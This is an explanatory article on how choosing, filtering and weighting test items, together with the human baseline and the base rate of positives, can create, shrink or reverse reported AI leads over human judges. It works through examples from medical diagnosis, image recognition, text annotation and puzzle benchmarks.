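# How test-set curation affects claims that AI outperforms human judges

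## What is being compared when AI is said to outperform human judges?

To test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system judges better than people, researchers usually give the same set of cases, or items, to the system and to some people, and score both against answers that they treat as correct. The human judge may be a radiologist looking for tumours, a forensic examiner deciding whether two photographs show the same face, or a reader guessing whether a machine wrote an essay. The reference standard is the answer that counts as correct, along with the method that produced it, such as a biopsy or a vote among experts. The human baseline is the people's measured performance. Curating the test set means deciding which items to include or remove, and in what proportions. These decisions can create, enlarge, hide or reverse an AI lead.

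In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a test of this kind in the journal *Science*. Their system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), runs a language model as a simulated panel of physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft's account of the benchmark, describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. A physician or an AI starts from a short abstract and must request every further finding from a gatekeeper program. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO named the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for physicians using textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians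 47%.

### Three claims in one headline

Journalists drew claims of varying breadth from these numbers. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) stayed close to the result, reporting that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Revell's (2026) headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, also specifies generalists and complex cases, but the web page's title has "doctors" instead of "generalist doctors". International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) drops both qualifications and compares the tool with "Real Doctors".

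Saying that AI outperforms human judges can mean at least three things. The narrowest claim is that the AI beat the people it was tested against on the items in the test. A wider claim is that it would beat ordinary practitioners on ordinary cases. The widest is that it could replace those practitioners.

The Microsoft figures show that the AI outscored the physicians on the test. They also give some support to the claim about typical practice, because the AI led on the emergency cases too. Its score there was 1.7 times the physicians', however, so "more than twice as accurate" does not hold for those cases. In an earlier version of the study, the AI scored 85.5% and 21 generalist physicians scored 20%. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that those physicians had no access to textbooks, imaging resources or colleagues. The 2026 figures partly address this objection.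 With references, the physicians scored 14 points higher but still trailed the AI by 47 points.

A claim that AI can replace physicians needs a different kind of evidence, because physicians also choose treatments. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that physicians remain better than AI at weighing treatment options. EconoTimes points out that the Microsoft simulation did not measure treatment quality or patient outcomes. The simulation also compared the AI with individual physicians, not specialist teams. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. That study would provide much more direct evidence about typical practice than journal cases do.

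### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Many judgements have two possible answers, so a table of four counts can describe how a judge did. In a made-up example, a judge looks at 200 scans, 40 of which show cancer.

| | Judge calls it positive | Judge calls it negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer present | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| No cancer | 32 | 128 | 160 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive items the judge correctly calls positive, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of negative items the judge correctly calls negative, here 128 of 160, or 80%. Overall accuracy is 164 of 200, or 82%, two percentage points higher than a judge would score by calling every scan negative.

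The two measures trade off against each other. A radiologist who sends more patients for biopsy will catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms, with no change in skill. The threshold at which a judge calls an item positive is the operating point. An AI system usually produces a score for each item, so researchers can plot its sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every threshold to get a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that the judge scores a random positive item above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

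An AI's sensitivity and specificity can be plotted as a curve across many thresholds, while each human reader often has only a single point. Comparing the curve with the average of those points can make the AI look better than it is. For example, two hypothetical readers are equally skilled, but a cautious one has 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, and a sparing one has 60% and 95%. Their average is 77.5% on both measures. If both readers lie on the same curve under a standard bell-curve model, either could reach about 87% sensitivity at 77.5% specificity by changing how readily they flag cases. The average therefore understates both readers' skill, and an AI whose curve passes just above it may still be worse than either.

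*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) showed how much averaging can matter by reanalyzing a well-known comparison of an AI with 22 dermatologists on skin cancer. The dermatologists' average point fell inside the AI's curve, but only 4 of the 22 were worse than that average when judged against the curved spread of their results. A summary curve fitted through all 22 gave the dermatologists an AUC of 0.97, against 0.94 for the AI. The 0.97 is approximate, because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read the dermatologists' points off a published graph and the fitted curve covers stretches where no dermatologist was operating. Still, naive averaging consistently understates people's performance and leaves the AI's curve unchanged. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite a systematic review that found such averages in at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out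 and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) follows a single radiologist in its mammography analysis because averaging has drawbacks.

### The lead as a weighted sum

Test sets mix items of different types: easy and difficult, common and rare, clear and blurred. If $A_k$ is the AI's accuracy on items of type $k$, $H_k$ the accuracy of the human judges on them, and $w_k$ the share of the test set that they make up, then

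$$\text{AI lead} = \sum_k w_k\,(A_k - H_k), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Test-set curation determines the weights in the formula, while the choice of human judges and their working conditions determines the human term. The reference standard affects both the AI and human accuracies because it determines which answers count as correct. The same formula gives the AI's lead in sensitivity when summed over only positive items, and its lead in specificity when summed over only negative items. For AUC, the weights apply to pairs of item types, one positive and one negative.

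Changing the mix of routine and difficult items in a test set can reverse whether people or the AI score higher, even if their accuracy on each type of item stays the same. In a hypothetical example, people score 95% on routine items and 50% on difficult ones, while the AI scores 90% and 70%. With equal numbers of each, the AI leads by 7.5 percentage points. With nine routine items for every difficult one, it trails by 2.5 points. The two tie when a fifth of the items are difficult.

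Reweighting case types can reverse a lead only if the AI is ahead on some types and behind on others. MAI-DxO led by 33 points on the emergency cases and by 47 or 61 on the journal cases, depending on whether the physicians had references, so no mixture of those two sets would put the physicians ahead. A different human baseline might reverse the lead, as might a type of case that neither set contains.

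No group of people is the natural default for the human term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, given the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. That sample suits a question about general human ability but would be a strange baseline for reading scans. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticizes "human-level" claims for depending on both the benchmark and the human sample, so that contradictory headlines can all rest on real measurements. The formula's terms are also not fully independent, because people may judge differently when positive items become more common. A change in the weights can therefore change the human accuracies too.

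### A breast ultrasound study, choice by choice

A reader study is an experiment in which clinicians judge a prepared set of cases outside their normal work. *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound* (Shen, Shamout and colleagues, 2021) describes one in unusual detail. Ten board-certified breast radiologists and an AI judged 1,024 breasts, of which 73 had cancer. The AI's AUC was 0.962, and the radiologists' average was 0.924. With its threshold set to match the radiologists' average sensitivity of 90.1%, the AI had a specificity of 85.6%, compared with their 80.7%. At equal specificity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.4 points higher, or about three cancers out of 73, but this result was less decisive because the confidence interval ran from just below zero to 7.5.

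Much of the AI's lead in specificity comes from the mix of items. Of the 951 breasts without cancer, 535 had undergone a biopsy that found only benign tissue and 416 had never needed one. Shen and colleagues give results for all 951 and for the biopsied group, so the results for the other 416 can be calculated by subtraction, subject to rounding.

| Breasts without cancer | Number | Radiologists' specificity | AI's specificity | AI lead, in points |
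|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy, benign result | 535 | 69.8% | 78.3% | 8.5 |
| No biopsy | 416 | 94.7% | 95.0% | 0.3 |
| All | 951 | 80.7% | 85.6% | 4.9 |

Nearly all of the AI's lead comes from breasts with a benign biopsy. A clinician had already found these breasts suspicious enough to biopsy, so the sample is heavy with items that had once misled a human, which favours the AI. They make up 56% of the cancer-free items in the reader study but only about 10% in the hospital test set from which the researchers drew it. Reweighting the results to match the hospital's proportions shrinks the lead from 4.9 points to about 1. This assumes that each group in the study resembles its counterpart in the hospital and that the radiologists would read the same way. A one-point lead would still spare several hundred false alarms across the roughly 78,000 cancer-free breasts in that test set.

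Other exclusions probably helped the radiologists. The researchers dropped cancers that the original clinician had scored as negative or benign, reasoning that the images usually did not show the tumour. This also removed any visible cancers that the clinician had overlooked, so those human errors were not counted. The researchers included breasts without a biopsy only if a radiologist had judged them likely benign and follow-up was consistent with that, so the reference standard for those cases partly depends on the kind of judgement being tested.

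The radiologists had more information than the AI but less than they would have in a clinic. They saw the patient's age, measurements of suspicious findings and the technologist's notes, including where the patient felt a lump or pain, while the AI had only the images. In a clinic, the radiologists would also have had earlier scans, medical records and often a mammogram. This makes it harder to tell from the study whether the AI would do better or worse against them in typical practice.

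Most of the scoring rules favoured the AI. Radiologists normally grade breast images on the BI-RADS scale, where 0 means the assessment is incomplete and the patient needs more imaging. The study did not allow a score of 0, although clinicians had given it to 12% of the same exams. The AI's threshold was chosen afterwards from the study data to match the readers, whereas a hospital would have to set it in advance. The threshold was matched to an average of ten operating points, which has the drawback that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer describe, although the AUC comparison does not have that problem. The AI's score was also an average over three trained models, while each radiologist read alone.

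The ten human readers had 15 years of experience on average, and nine had completed a fellowship in breast imaging, so they were a stronger baseline than general radiologists would be. The AI had the advantage of having trained on other patients from the same hospital network as the test patients. Its AUC was 0.927 on 780 images from a hospital in Cairo, compared with 0.976 on the full New York test set. Shen and colleagues attributed the gap to differences in how the images were taken, and a second reader study on the Cairo images led them to the same conclusions as the first.

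The study therefore gives firm evidence that the AI outperformed radiologists on the test, but it supports a much smaller advantage in typical practice. It gives little support for replacing radiologists with AI. When the researchers averaged each radiologist's score with the AI's, specificity rose to 88.0% at the radiologists' own sensitivity levels, which was higher than the AI's specificity alone.

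### Reasons to curate

The researchers had reason not to choose the 1,024 breasts at random. About 1.7% of the breasts in the hospital test set had cancer, so a random sample of that size would have contained around 17 cancers, too few to measure sensitivity with any precision. Reaching 73 cancers would have required about 4,400 breasts and, with ten radiologists reading each one, 44,000 readings instead of 10,240.

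Enrichment, the practice of raising the share of positive or difficult items, is routine because positives are rare and experts are expensive. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports a study in Singapore with 17 radiologists and 500 cases, half of them cancers. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the researchers used all 129 eligible malignant cases from a six-year period and an equal number of benign ones drawn at random. They told the readers about the even split and warn that measures that depend on prevalence, the share of positive items, do not apply to clinical practice. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks suspicious areas for radiologists, the US Food and Drug Administration allows enriched studies as a substitute for field trials when a disease is rare, but cautions that enrichment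 will probably alter how the readers perform.

Faulty labels are another reason to remove items. If nobody followed up a patient whose scan looked clear, the "no cancer" label may be wrong, and a judge who spots the tumour is marked wrong. Stricter checking also has a drawback, because the items with a firm answer are rarely a random sample of all items. The choice of reference standard can also change the scores. *A systematic review of the diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-based computer programs* (2019) covers software for finding tuberculosis on chest X-rays. The median AUC was 0.88 in studies where human readers supplied the answers and 0.77 in studies where laboratory tests did. The difference was not statistically significant, but software that learns to match radiologists' readings would produce that pattern.

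Finally, easy items do little to distinguish between good judges. The 416 breasts without a biopsy took up two-fifths of the radiologists' work, and the radiologists and the AI differed by 0.3 points on them. Researchers who want to rank strong performers with a limited number of readings therefore have good reason to choose difficult items. The FDA encourages this practice, which it calls stress testing, because it allows smaller studies. The agency also notes that such a test will exaggerate the software's benefit if the software helps most on difficult cases, and it advises against choosing cases by how well the software does on them.

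## How does selecting items by difficulty change who wins?

Suppose a test has 70 easy items and 30 hard ones. People score 95% on the easy items and 70% on the hard ones, while an AI scores 98% and 50%. On the full set, people lead 87.5% to 83.6%. If the researchers leave out the hard items, the AI leads 98% to 95%, although neither side's skill has changed. The two sides tie when hard items make up about 13% of the set, so dropping just 20 of the 30 hard items puts the AI slightly ahead.

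Difficulty filtering means keeping or dropping items according to how hard they were for people or models. A filter helps whichever side does relatively worse on the items it removes. Reweighting can correct for a known mix of easy and hard items, but not for a type of item that the filter removed entirely.

### Dropping disputed or unreadable items

When two experts disagree about an item, researchers often drop it because it has no agreed correct answer. If those experts are also the human baseline, they score 100%, because their shared answer is counted as correct on every remaining item. If the AI is compared with other people, dropping these items helps whichever side does worse on ambiguous items.

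*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk at labeling tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. It measured accuracy against labels from two trained political science students, counting only texts on which both students agreed. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average.

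The students agreed 79% of the time on average, so the accuracy comparison leaves out roughly a fifth of the labels, too few to explain ChatGPT's lead. If ChatGPT and the crowd workers had done equally well on the missing fifth, ChatGPT would still lead by about 20 points overall. To erase that lead, the crowd workers would have had to outscore ChatGPT by about 94 points on the disputed texts. Leaving out those texts may even have shrunk the lead, because ChatGPT's advantage tended to be larger on tasks where the students agreed less. However, that correlation was modest (−0.37), and it compares whole tasks, not texts within a task.

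The result is not evidence that ChatGPT beat the students, because the students defined the correct answers and so could not lose on accuracy. Gilardi and colleagues found that two runs of ChatGPT agreed with each other more often (91% or 97%, depending on a randomness setting) than two students did. But two runs can agree by making the same mistake, and on one relevance task ChatGPT matched the students' agreed answer only 59% of the time.

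A later experiment, reported in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), included the disputed texts. For each coding task, researchers gave 165 US crowd workers the 10 texts on which language models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. They measured agreement between annotators without assuming that any human label was correct. Language models agreed with the human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the coders consistently less often. The AI lead over crowd workers therefore does not depend on dropping hard texts.

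Dropping items that a system cannot process favours the system, since people usually have to answer everything. It can also change the ranking of two models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) tested models on 2,500 difficult academic questions, about 14% of which include an image. DeepSeek-R1 could not read images, so it took only the text questions and scored 8.5%. OpenAI's o1 took the whole exam and scored 8.0%. If the image questions had counted as failures, DeepSeek-R1 would have scored about 7.3%, behind o1. On the text questions alone, DeepSeek-R1 was ahead, with 8.5% to o1's 7.8%. A hospital considering a program that rejects one scan in seven would want to see the score with the rejections included.

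### Keeping the items that one side fails

Selecting items that people get wrong favours the AI, as the benign biopsies did in the breast ultrasound study. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect. A detection test that uses only the most convincing fakes has the same bias.

Researchers can also pick items by the AI's own results. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* to hold the AI's accuracy constant while they studied when people follow its advice. Each participant solved ten hard RAVEN puzzles, in which one panel is missing from an abstract pattern. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People working alone scored 24.6%, compared with the AI's 60%. That 35-point gap doesn't measure how much better the AI is at such puzzles, because the researchers fixed its score when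 they chose them. In a related experiment, they told participants that the AI's historical accuracy was about 76%.

The choice of 60% also affects whether people with AI help beat the AI alone. In a further experiment with questions from the US law school admission test, people who saw the AI's answers and explanations scored 72.5%, above the 60% that the researchers had again fixed for the AI. These participants accepted 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. If those rates held on other sets of questions, and the AI were right on a share $p$ of them, the assisted people would score

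$$0.892\,p + 0.475\,(1-p).$$

People using the AI score lower than the AI alone once it is right more than about 81% of the time. If it were right on 90% of questions, for example, the same people would score about 85%. The 81% threshold is only approximate, because people might check an AI less, or trust it more, when its errors are rare.

Keeping items that current models fail favours people. Humanity's Last Exam used this filter because leading models already scored above 90% on older exams. Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed questions, and the organisers tested each one on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer could go forward only if every model failed it, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed, and expert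 review cut these to the final 2,500. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the contributor to adjust the question, for example by changing the number of answer choices.

The models that Phan and colleagues tested scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, but also describe them as a significant gap between models and experts. The filter made low model scores almost certain, and the results table has no human scores for comparison. An expert in one subject would presumably fail most questions in the hundred or so others. The scores also date from early 2025, when Phan and colleagues already thought models could plausibly score above 50% by the end of that year, so they don't show how well today's models would do.

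### Selection on chance

That filter used both GPT-4o and o1, yet they scored 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. The multiple-choice exception explains some of their correct answers. The rest come from chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs and so got some questions right that it had missed during filtering.

Selecting items by how a person or model did on them can distort that person's or model's score. Suppose a person has a 70% chance of being right on every item, and researchers keep only the items this person got right. The person's score on those items is 100%, but a new person of equal skill scores 70%, because the items are no easier than before. The reverse happens when researchers keep only the items a model got wrong. If that model had a 70% chance of being right on each item, its score on the remaining items is zero, while an equally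 good model scores 70%.

Real items do differ in difficulty, so a filter usually makes the set somewhat easier or harder as well. Let $p$ be the chance that a person of a given skill gets a particular item right, and suppose that people's errors on that item are independent. If the researchers keep the items that one such person got right, a second person can expect to score

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]},$$

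where both averages run over all the items before filtering. If half the items have $p = 0.9$ and the other half $p = 0.5$, people average 70% before filtering and the second person scores about 76% after it. The first person's score rises by 30 points, of which about 6 reflect easier items and 24 reflect luck. To avoid the error, researchers need fresh answers from people or models that had no part in choosing the items.

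Chance in the selection of photographs distorted a major test of image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original. The researchers had tried to match the two sets for difficulty, using the share of paid annotators who accepted each photograph's label. But only about ten annotators judged each photograph, so some doubtful photographs got high shares by luck.

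Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. After ten flips each, a few fair coins will have landed heads every time, and only more flips can distinguish them from the rigged ones. They therefore asked 40 annotators about each photograph. The acceptance rate was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas earlier measurements had found a slightly higher rate for the new ones. After correction, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

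The drop may also come from the usual scoring rule, which accepts only one label even though many of the photographs show several objects. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports tests of 315 networks in which drops of 6 to 14 points shrank to between 0 and 6 when the measure allowed for several valid labels. The two explanations may overlap, so their effects cannot simply be added.

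### "Solved by people" as a filter

Keeping only items that somebody solved favours people, and it can also produce a misleading human score. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who solved 62% of the 13,405 test grids they attempted. A puzzle remained eligible only if at least two people solved at least part of it within their first two tries.

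*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition built around these puzzles, accordingly states that at least two people solved each task. This is good evidence that the puzzles are solvable without training, but the implied 100% is a poor estimate of what one person would score. On the final set, people solved 66% of the grids they attempted, or 75% when results are grouped by puzzle.

A group can solve nearly every puzzle in a set even when each person solves only a moderate share. If everyone had a 62% chance on every puzzle and seven people tried each one, about 99% of the puzzles would have at least two solvers. The original ARC puzzles show the same contrast between a group and a person. According to *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people tried each puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles had at least one solver.

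The filter's effect on the human average is hard to isolate. The rise from 62% to 66% may partly reflect selecting puzzles on which people happened to do well, but Chollet and colleagues also moved puzzles that most people found easy into a training set, which would lower the average. Humans were far ahead either way in May 2025, when the best model they list scored 3.0%. For a much stronger model, a claim to outperform humans would depend on which human figure was used. A score of 80% would beat the average participant but fall short of "100% solved by humans". The competition's grand prize required 85%, also well above the average participant.

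### Do people and models find the same items hard?

If people and models struggled with exactly the same items, filtering would move both scores together and matter much less. Recht and colleagues provide evidence of some overlap. They built three versions of their new ImageNet test set from the same pool and removed incorrectly labelled photographs from each. In the version where annotators accepted the labels 73% of the time on average, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original set. In the version where acceptance averaged 93%, models scored 2.1 points higher. The selection rule alone thus changed model accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the range across all the convolutional networks tested except the oldest designs.

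People's scores can stay level while models' scores fall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and on a new version of it on which models scored lower.

Recht and colleagues also tested people on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. They asked nine graduate students to label roughly the 5% of images that models most often got wrong, 500 from the original test set and 115 from a replication. The students averaged about 77% accuracy on the original images and 78% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues tentatively concluded that the new set was harder only for models.

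The students' scores also suggest that images hard for models are harder than usual for people. The students got more than a fifth of these images wrong, with only ten classes to choose from. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that across the whole CIFAR-10 test set, the most common of about 50 human votes per image disagrees with the label on 0.8% of images. A vote among 50 people is more accurate than most individuals, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide. A test made of model failures is therefore likely to lower people's scores too, though by less than it lowers the models'.

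The winner can also depend on the subject of the images. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) compared two models with the best human labeller from an earlier study on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The models won over all classes, but the person was slightly ahead on classes of objects, so removing the plants and animals would have changed the winner.

### Telling a faulty item from a hard one

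A serious argument for filtering is that it can remove items with wrong official answers. But these items look like hard ones, because good judges score poorly on both.

Selecting the items that models fail also concentrates errors in the answer key. Guo measured this effect using ImageNet's 50,000 original test photographs, which two separate projects have relabelled. By the relabelling that Guo treats as primary, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Guo selected the 1,892 photographs that all of 66 classifiers failed. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were the kind that a builder of hard tests wants, showing a single, correctly labelled object when no classifier named anything present in the photograph. Guo's figures imply that about 21% of all wrongly labelled photographs were selected this way, compared with less than 2% of correctly labelled ones.

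Dropping the hardest items has the opposite drawback, because it removes good items along with faulty ones. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which AI judges compare two conversations, one of which contains a single planted flaw. The table tracks the test's 1,200 pairs through the filters.

| Filter | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the pair is inconsistent | 6 | 1,194 |
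| Conversations do not follow the plan | 163 | 1,031 |
| Claims lack support in the source document | 210 | 821 |
| All AI judges gave the same verdict | 118 | 703 |
| Human auditors found a fault or ambiguity | 17 | 686 |
| Hardest 5% for the AI judges | 34 | 652 |

Tang and colleagues justified the last cut with an audit of 120 pairs, which found that faulty and ambiguous pairs were concentrated among the most difficult. Restoring the hardest pairs left the ranking of the 21 AI judges almost unchanged, so the cut did little harm to comparisons among them. The same set would be unsuitable for comparing those judges with people, because it contains no pairs that every AI judge got wrong, and people might have judged some of those pairs correctly.

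The model that writes and checks the items can affect the rankings as much as the filters do. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the items for the main test and ranked second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third.

To separate faulty items from hard ones, researchers need evidence beyond the judges' scores. They can have new annotators answer without seeing the official answer or anyone else's response. If the annotators agree on a different answer, the official one is suspect. For 71% of the failed photographs in Guo's study, at least one classifier had named something that really was in the picture, which is a similar clue that the official answer may be faulty.

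Disputed items should then go back to the people who wrote them. In a check of the biology, chemistry and health questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the disagreement rate was 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, but 18% when several experts reviewed it and its writer could reply. In some cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that resolved the dispute, so the question was hard but sound. Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam.

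Some items will stay unresolved. ImageNet's two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of photographs. Tang and colleagues' auditors had a separate category for ambiguous pairs, which is better than counting each one as sound or faulty. Researchers can then report scores with and without the ambiguous items. If the same side wins both times, dropping those items did not produce the lead.

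Human review after a model filter appears to limit label errors. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a model had failed and that people then selected because they clearly showed a single object. An annotator who could not see the labels judged about 10% of them wrong, no more than in ImageNet. ImageNet-Hard is also made up of model failures, with 2,280 photographs removed because their labels were debatable. Guo found that 32% of its photographs drawn from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Even so, scoring against corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy on that part of the test by only about one point and moved the top ten models by at most two places.

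## How does the share of positive cases change the result?

A test set can have a different share of positive cases even if the kinds of items stay the same. For example, fewer than 1% of screening mammograms show cancer, but in some reader studies half the mammograms do. Raising the share of positives makes overall accuracy depend more on sensitivity and less on specificity. It can also change how people judge, since a radiologist who keeps finding cancers may start to flag more scans. If an AI judges each scan separately against a fixed threshold, a higher share of positives can change its overall accuracy but not how it judges each scan.

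### The arithmetic

If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)\,Sp.$$

Suppose people have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, while an AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 88%. The AI is more accurate overall when 50% of cases are positive (89.0% to 87.5%), but people are more accurate when 1% are (94.9% to 88.0%). The two are equally accurate when about 41% of cases are positive, because the AI's 10-point advantage on positive cases then offsets its 7-point disadvantage on negative ones.

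This reversal can occur with almost no difference in skill. Under the standard bell-curve model, both judges in the example have an AUC of about 0.96, but the AI flags items more readily. If its developers raised the threshold until specificity reached 95%, its sensitivity would fall to about 79%, one point below the people's. The AI's lower threshold therefore helps it when half the test items are positive and hurts it when only 1% are. Base rates matter similarly in predicting reoffending and in detecting lies, where people's tendency to believe what they hear helps them when most statements are true.

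At 1% prevalence, a judge who called every item negative would beat both the people and the AI, with an accuracy of 99%.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

The same example looks different as a count of patients. Among 10,000 people screened at 1% prevalence, 100 have the disease.

| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Positives found, out of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,188 |
| Positive predictive value | 13.9% | 7.0% |

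Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct. At 50% prevalence it would be 94% for the human judges and 88% for the AI, so a test set enriched with positive cases doesn't show how many false alarms either would raise in practice.

The AI finds ten more patients with the disease and raises 693 more false alarms. Which judge is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and accuracy treats the two as equally bad. Net benefit lets the user set the exchange rate. If finding one more positive is worth $r$ false alarms, then

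$$\text{net benefit} = \pi\,Se - \frac{(1-\pi)(1-Sp)}{r}.$$

If finding one case is worth $r$ false alarms, a score can be calculated as the number of cases found minus the number of false alarms divided by $r$. For 10,000 patients, people score $80 - 495/r$ and the AI scores $90 - 1188/r$. The AI leads by 78 to 75 when $r$ is 100, but people lead by 70 to 66 when $r$ is 50. The two tie when $r$ is about 69.

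At 50% prevalence, the AI would be the better choice if finding a case mattered more than 0.7 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, which nearly everyone would accept for cancer. So the enriched test makes the choice look easy, even though reasonable people could disagree about it at the prevalence found in practice.

### Why AUC can stay the same while people change

Prevalence has no arithmetical effect on AUC, because adding more positives of the same kind does not change the chance that a judge ranks a positive item above a negative one. If the judge's behaviour is fixed, AUC, sensitivity and specificity are each the same at any prevalence.

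Human readers may judge cases differently when positives are rare. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Clinical Impact of 939 Chest Radiographs* relays an example from the radiologist Harold Kundel, in which a test with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a positive predictive value of 83% at a prevalence of 5% but only 4.5% at 0.05%. Kundel suggested that at low prevalence, readers may unconsciously flag fewer cases to limit false alarms, and so miss more real positives.

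A reader who sets a stricter threshold for calling a case positive moves along the same ROC curve, so sensitivity falls and specificity rises but AUC does not change. If the reader also searches less carefully, they drop to a lower curve and AUC falls too. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes earlier experiments as pointing to both effects, with observers demanding more evidence before reporting a rare target and giving up sooner when they see none. AUC alone would not show the change in threshold.

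### Rare targets in the laboratory

In the best-known demonstration, an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched cluttered displays somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. According to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), they missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained a target and 30% when only 1% did.

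Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these observers had seen the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among other objects, and gave half of them a key for correcting their previous answer. Without that key, misses rose from 10% at 50% prevalence to 31% at 2% prevalence. With it, they rose only from 4% to 10%, a change that was not statistically significant. But each group had ten people, and each person saw only 20 targets at 2% prevalence, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

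Haste cannot be the whole explanation. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an abstract about a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. False alarms rose, as they would if people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target, but the frequent "target present" answers were no faster than usual. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed misses at low prevalence mainly to lapses of attention. These causes can operate together, but they would affect a comparison with AI differently. An AI does not press the wrong key or daydream, so it would have a real advantage over people who do, whereas a change of threshold need not reflect any difference in ability.

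How often each type of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A test set with the right overall prevalence could therefore still make people look better at spotting cancer than they are at work if it includes several examples of every unusual cancer.

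### Radiologists inside and outside the clinic

Radiologists spend much longer on each image than the people in these search experiments, and the evidence about them is less consistent. In 2003, Gur and colleagues had 14 readers look for three kinds of chest abnormality at five levels of prevalence and detected no difference in AUC. In *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalysed the data and found that readers' confidence ratings had risen by similar amounts for positive and negative cases, which explains why AUC did not change.

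However, readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rarer, which is puzzling because the search experiments would lead us to expect less confidence. A rating in an experiment is not a decision to call a patient back, so the readers may have been using the scale differently rather than flagging more patients. Still, the result is weak support for the usual account of the prevalence effect.

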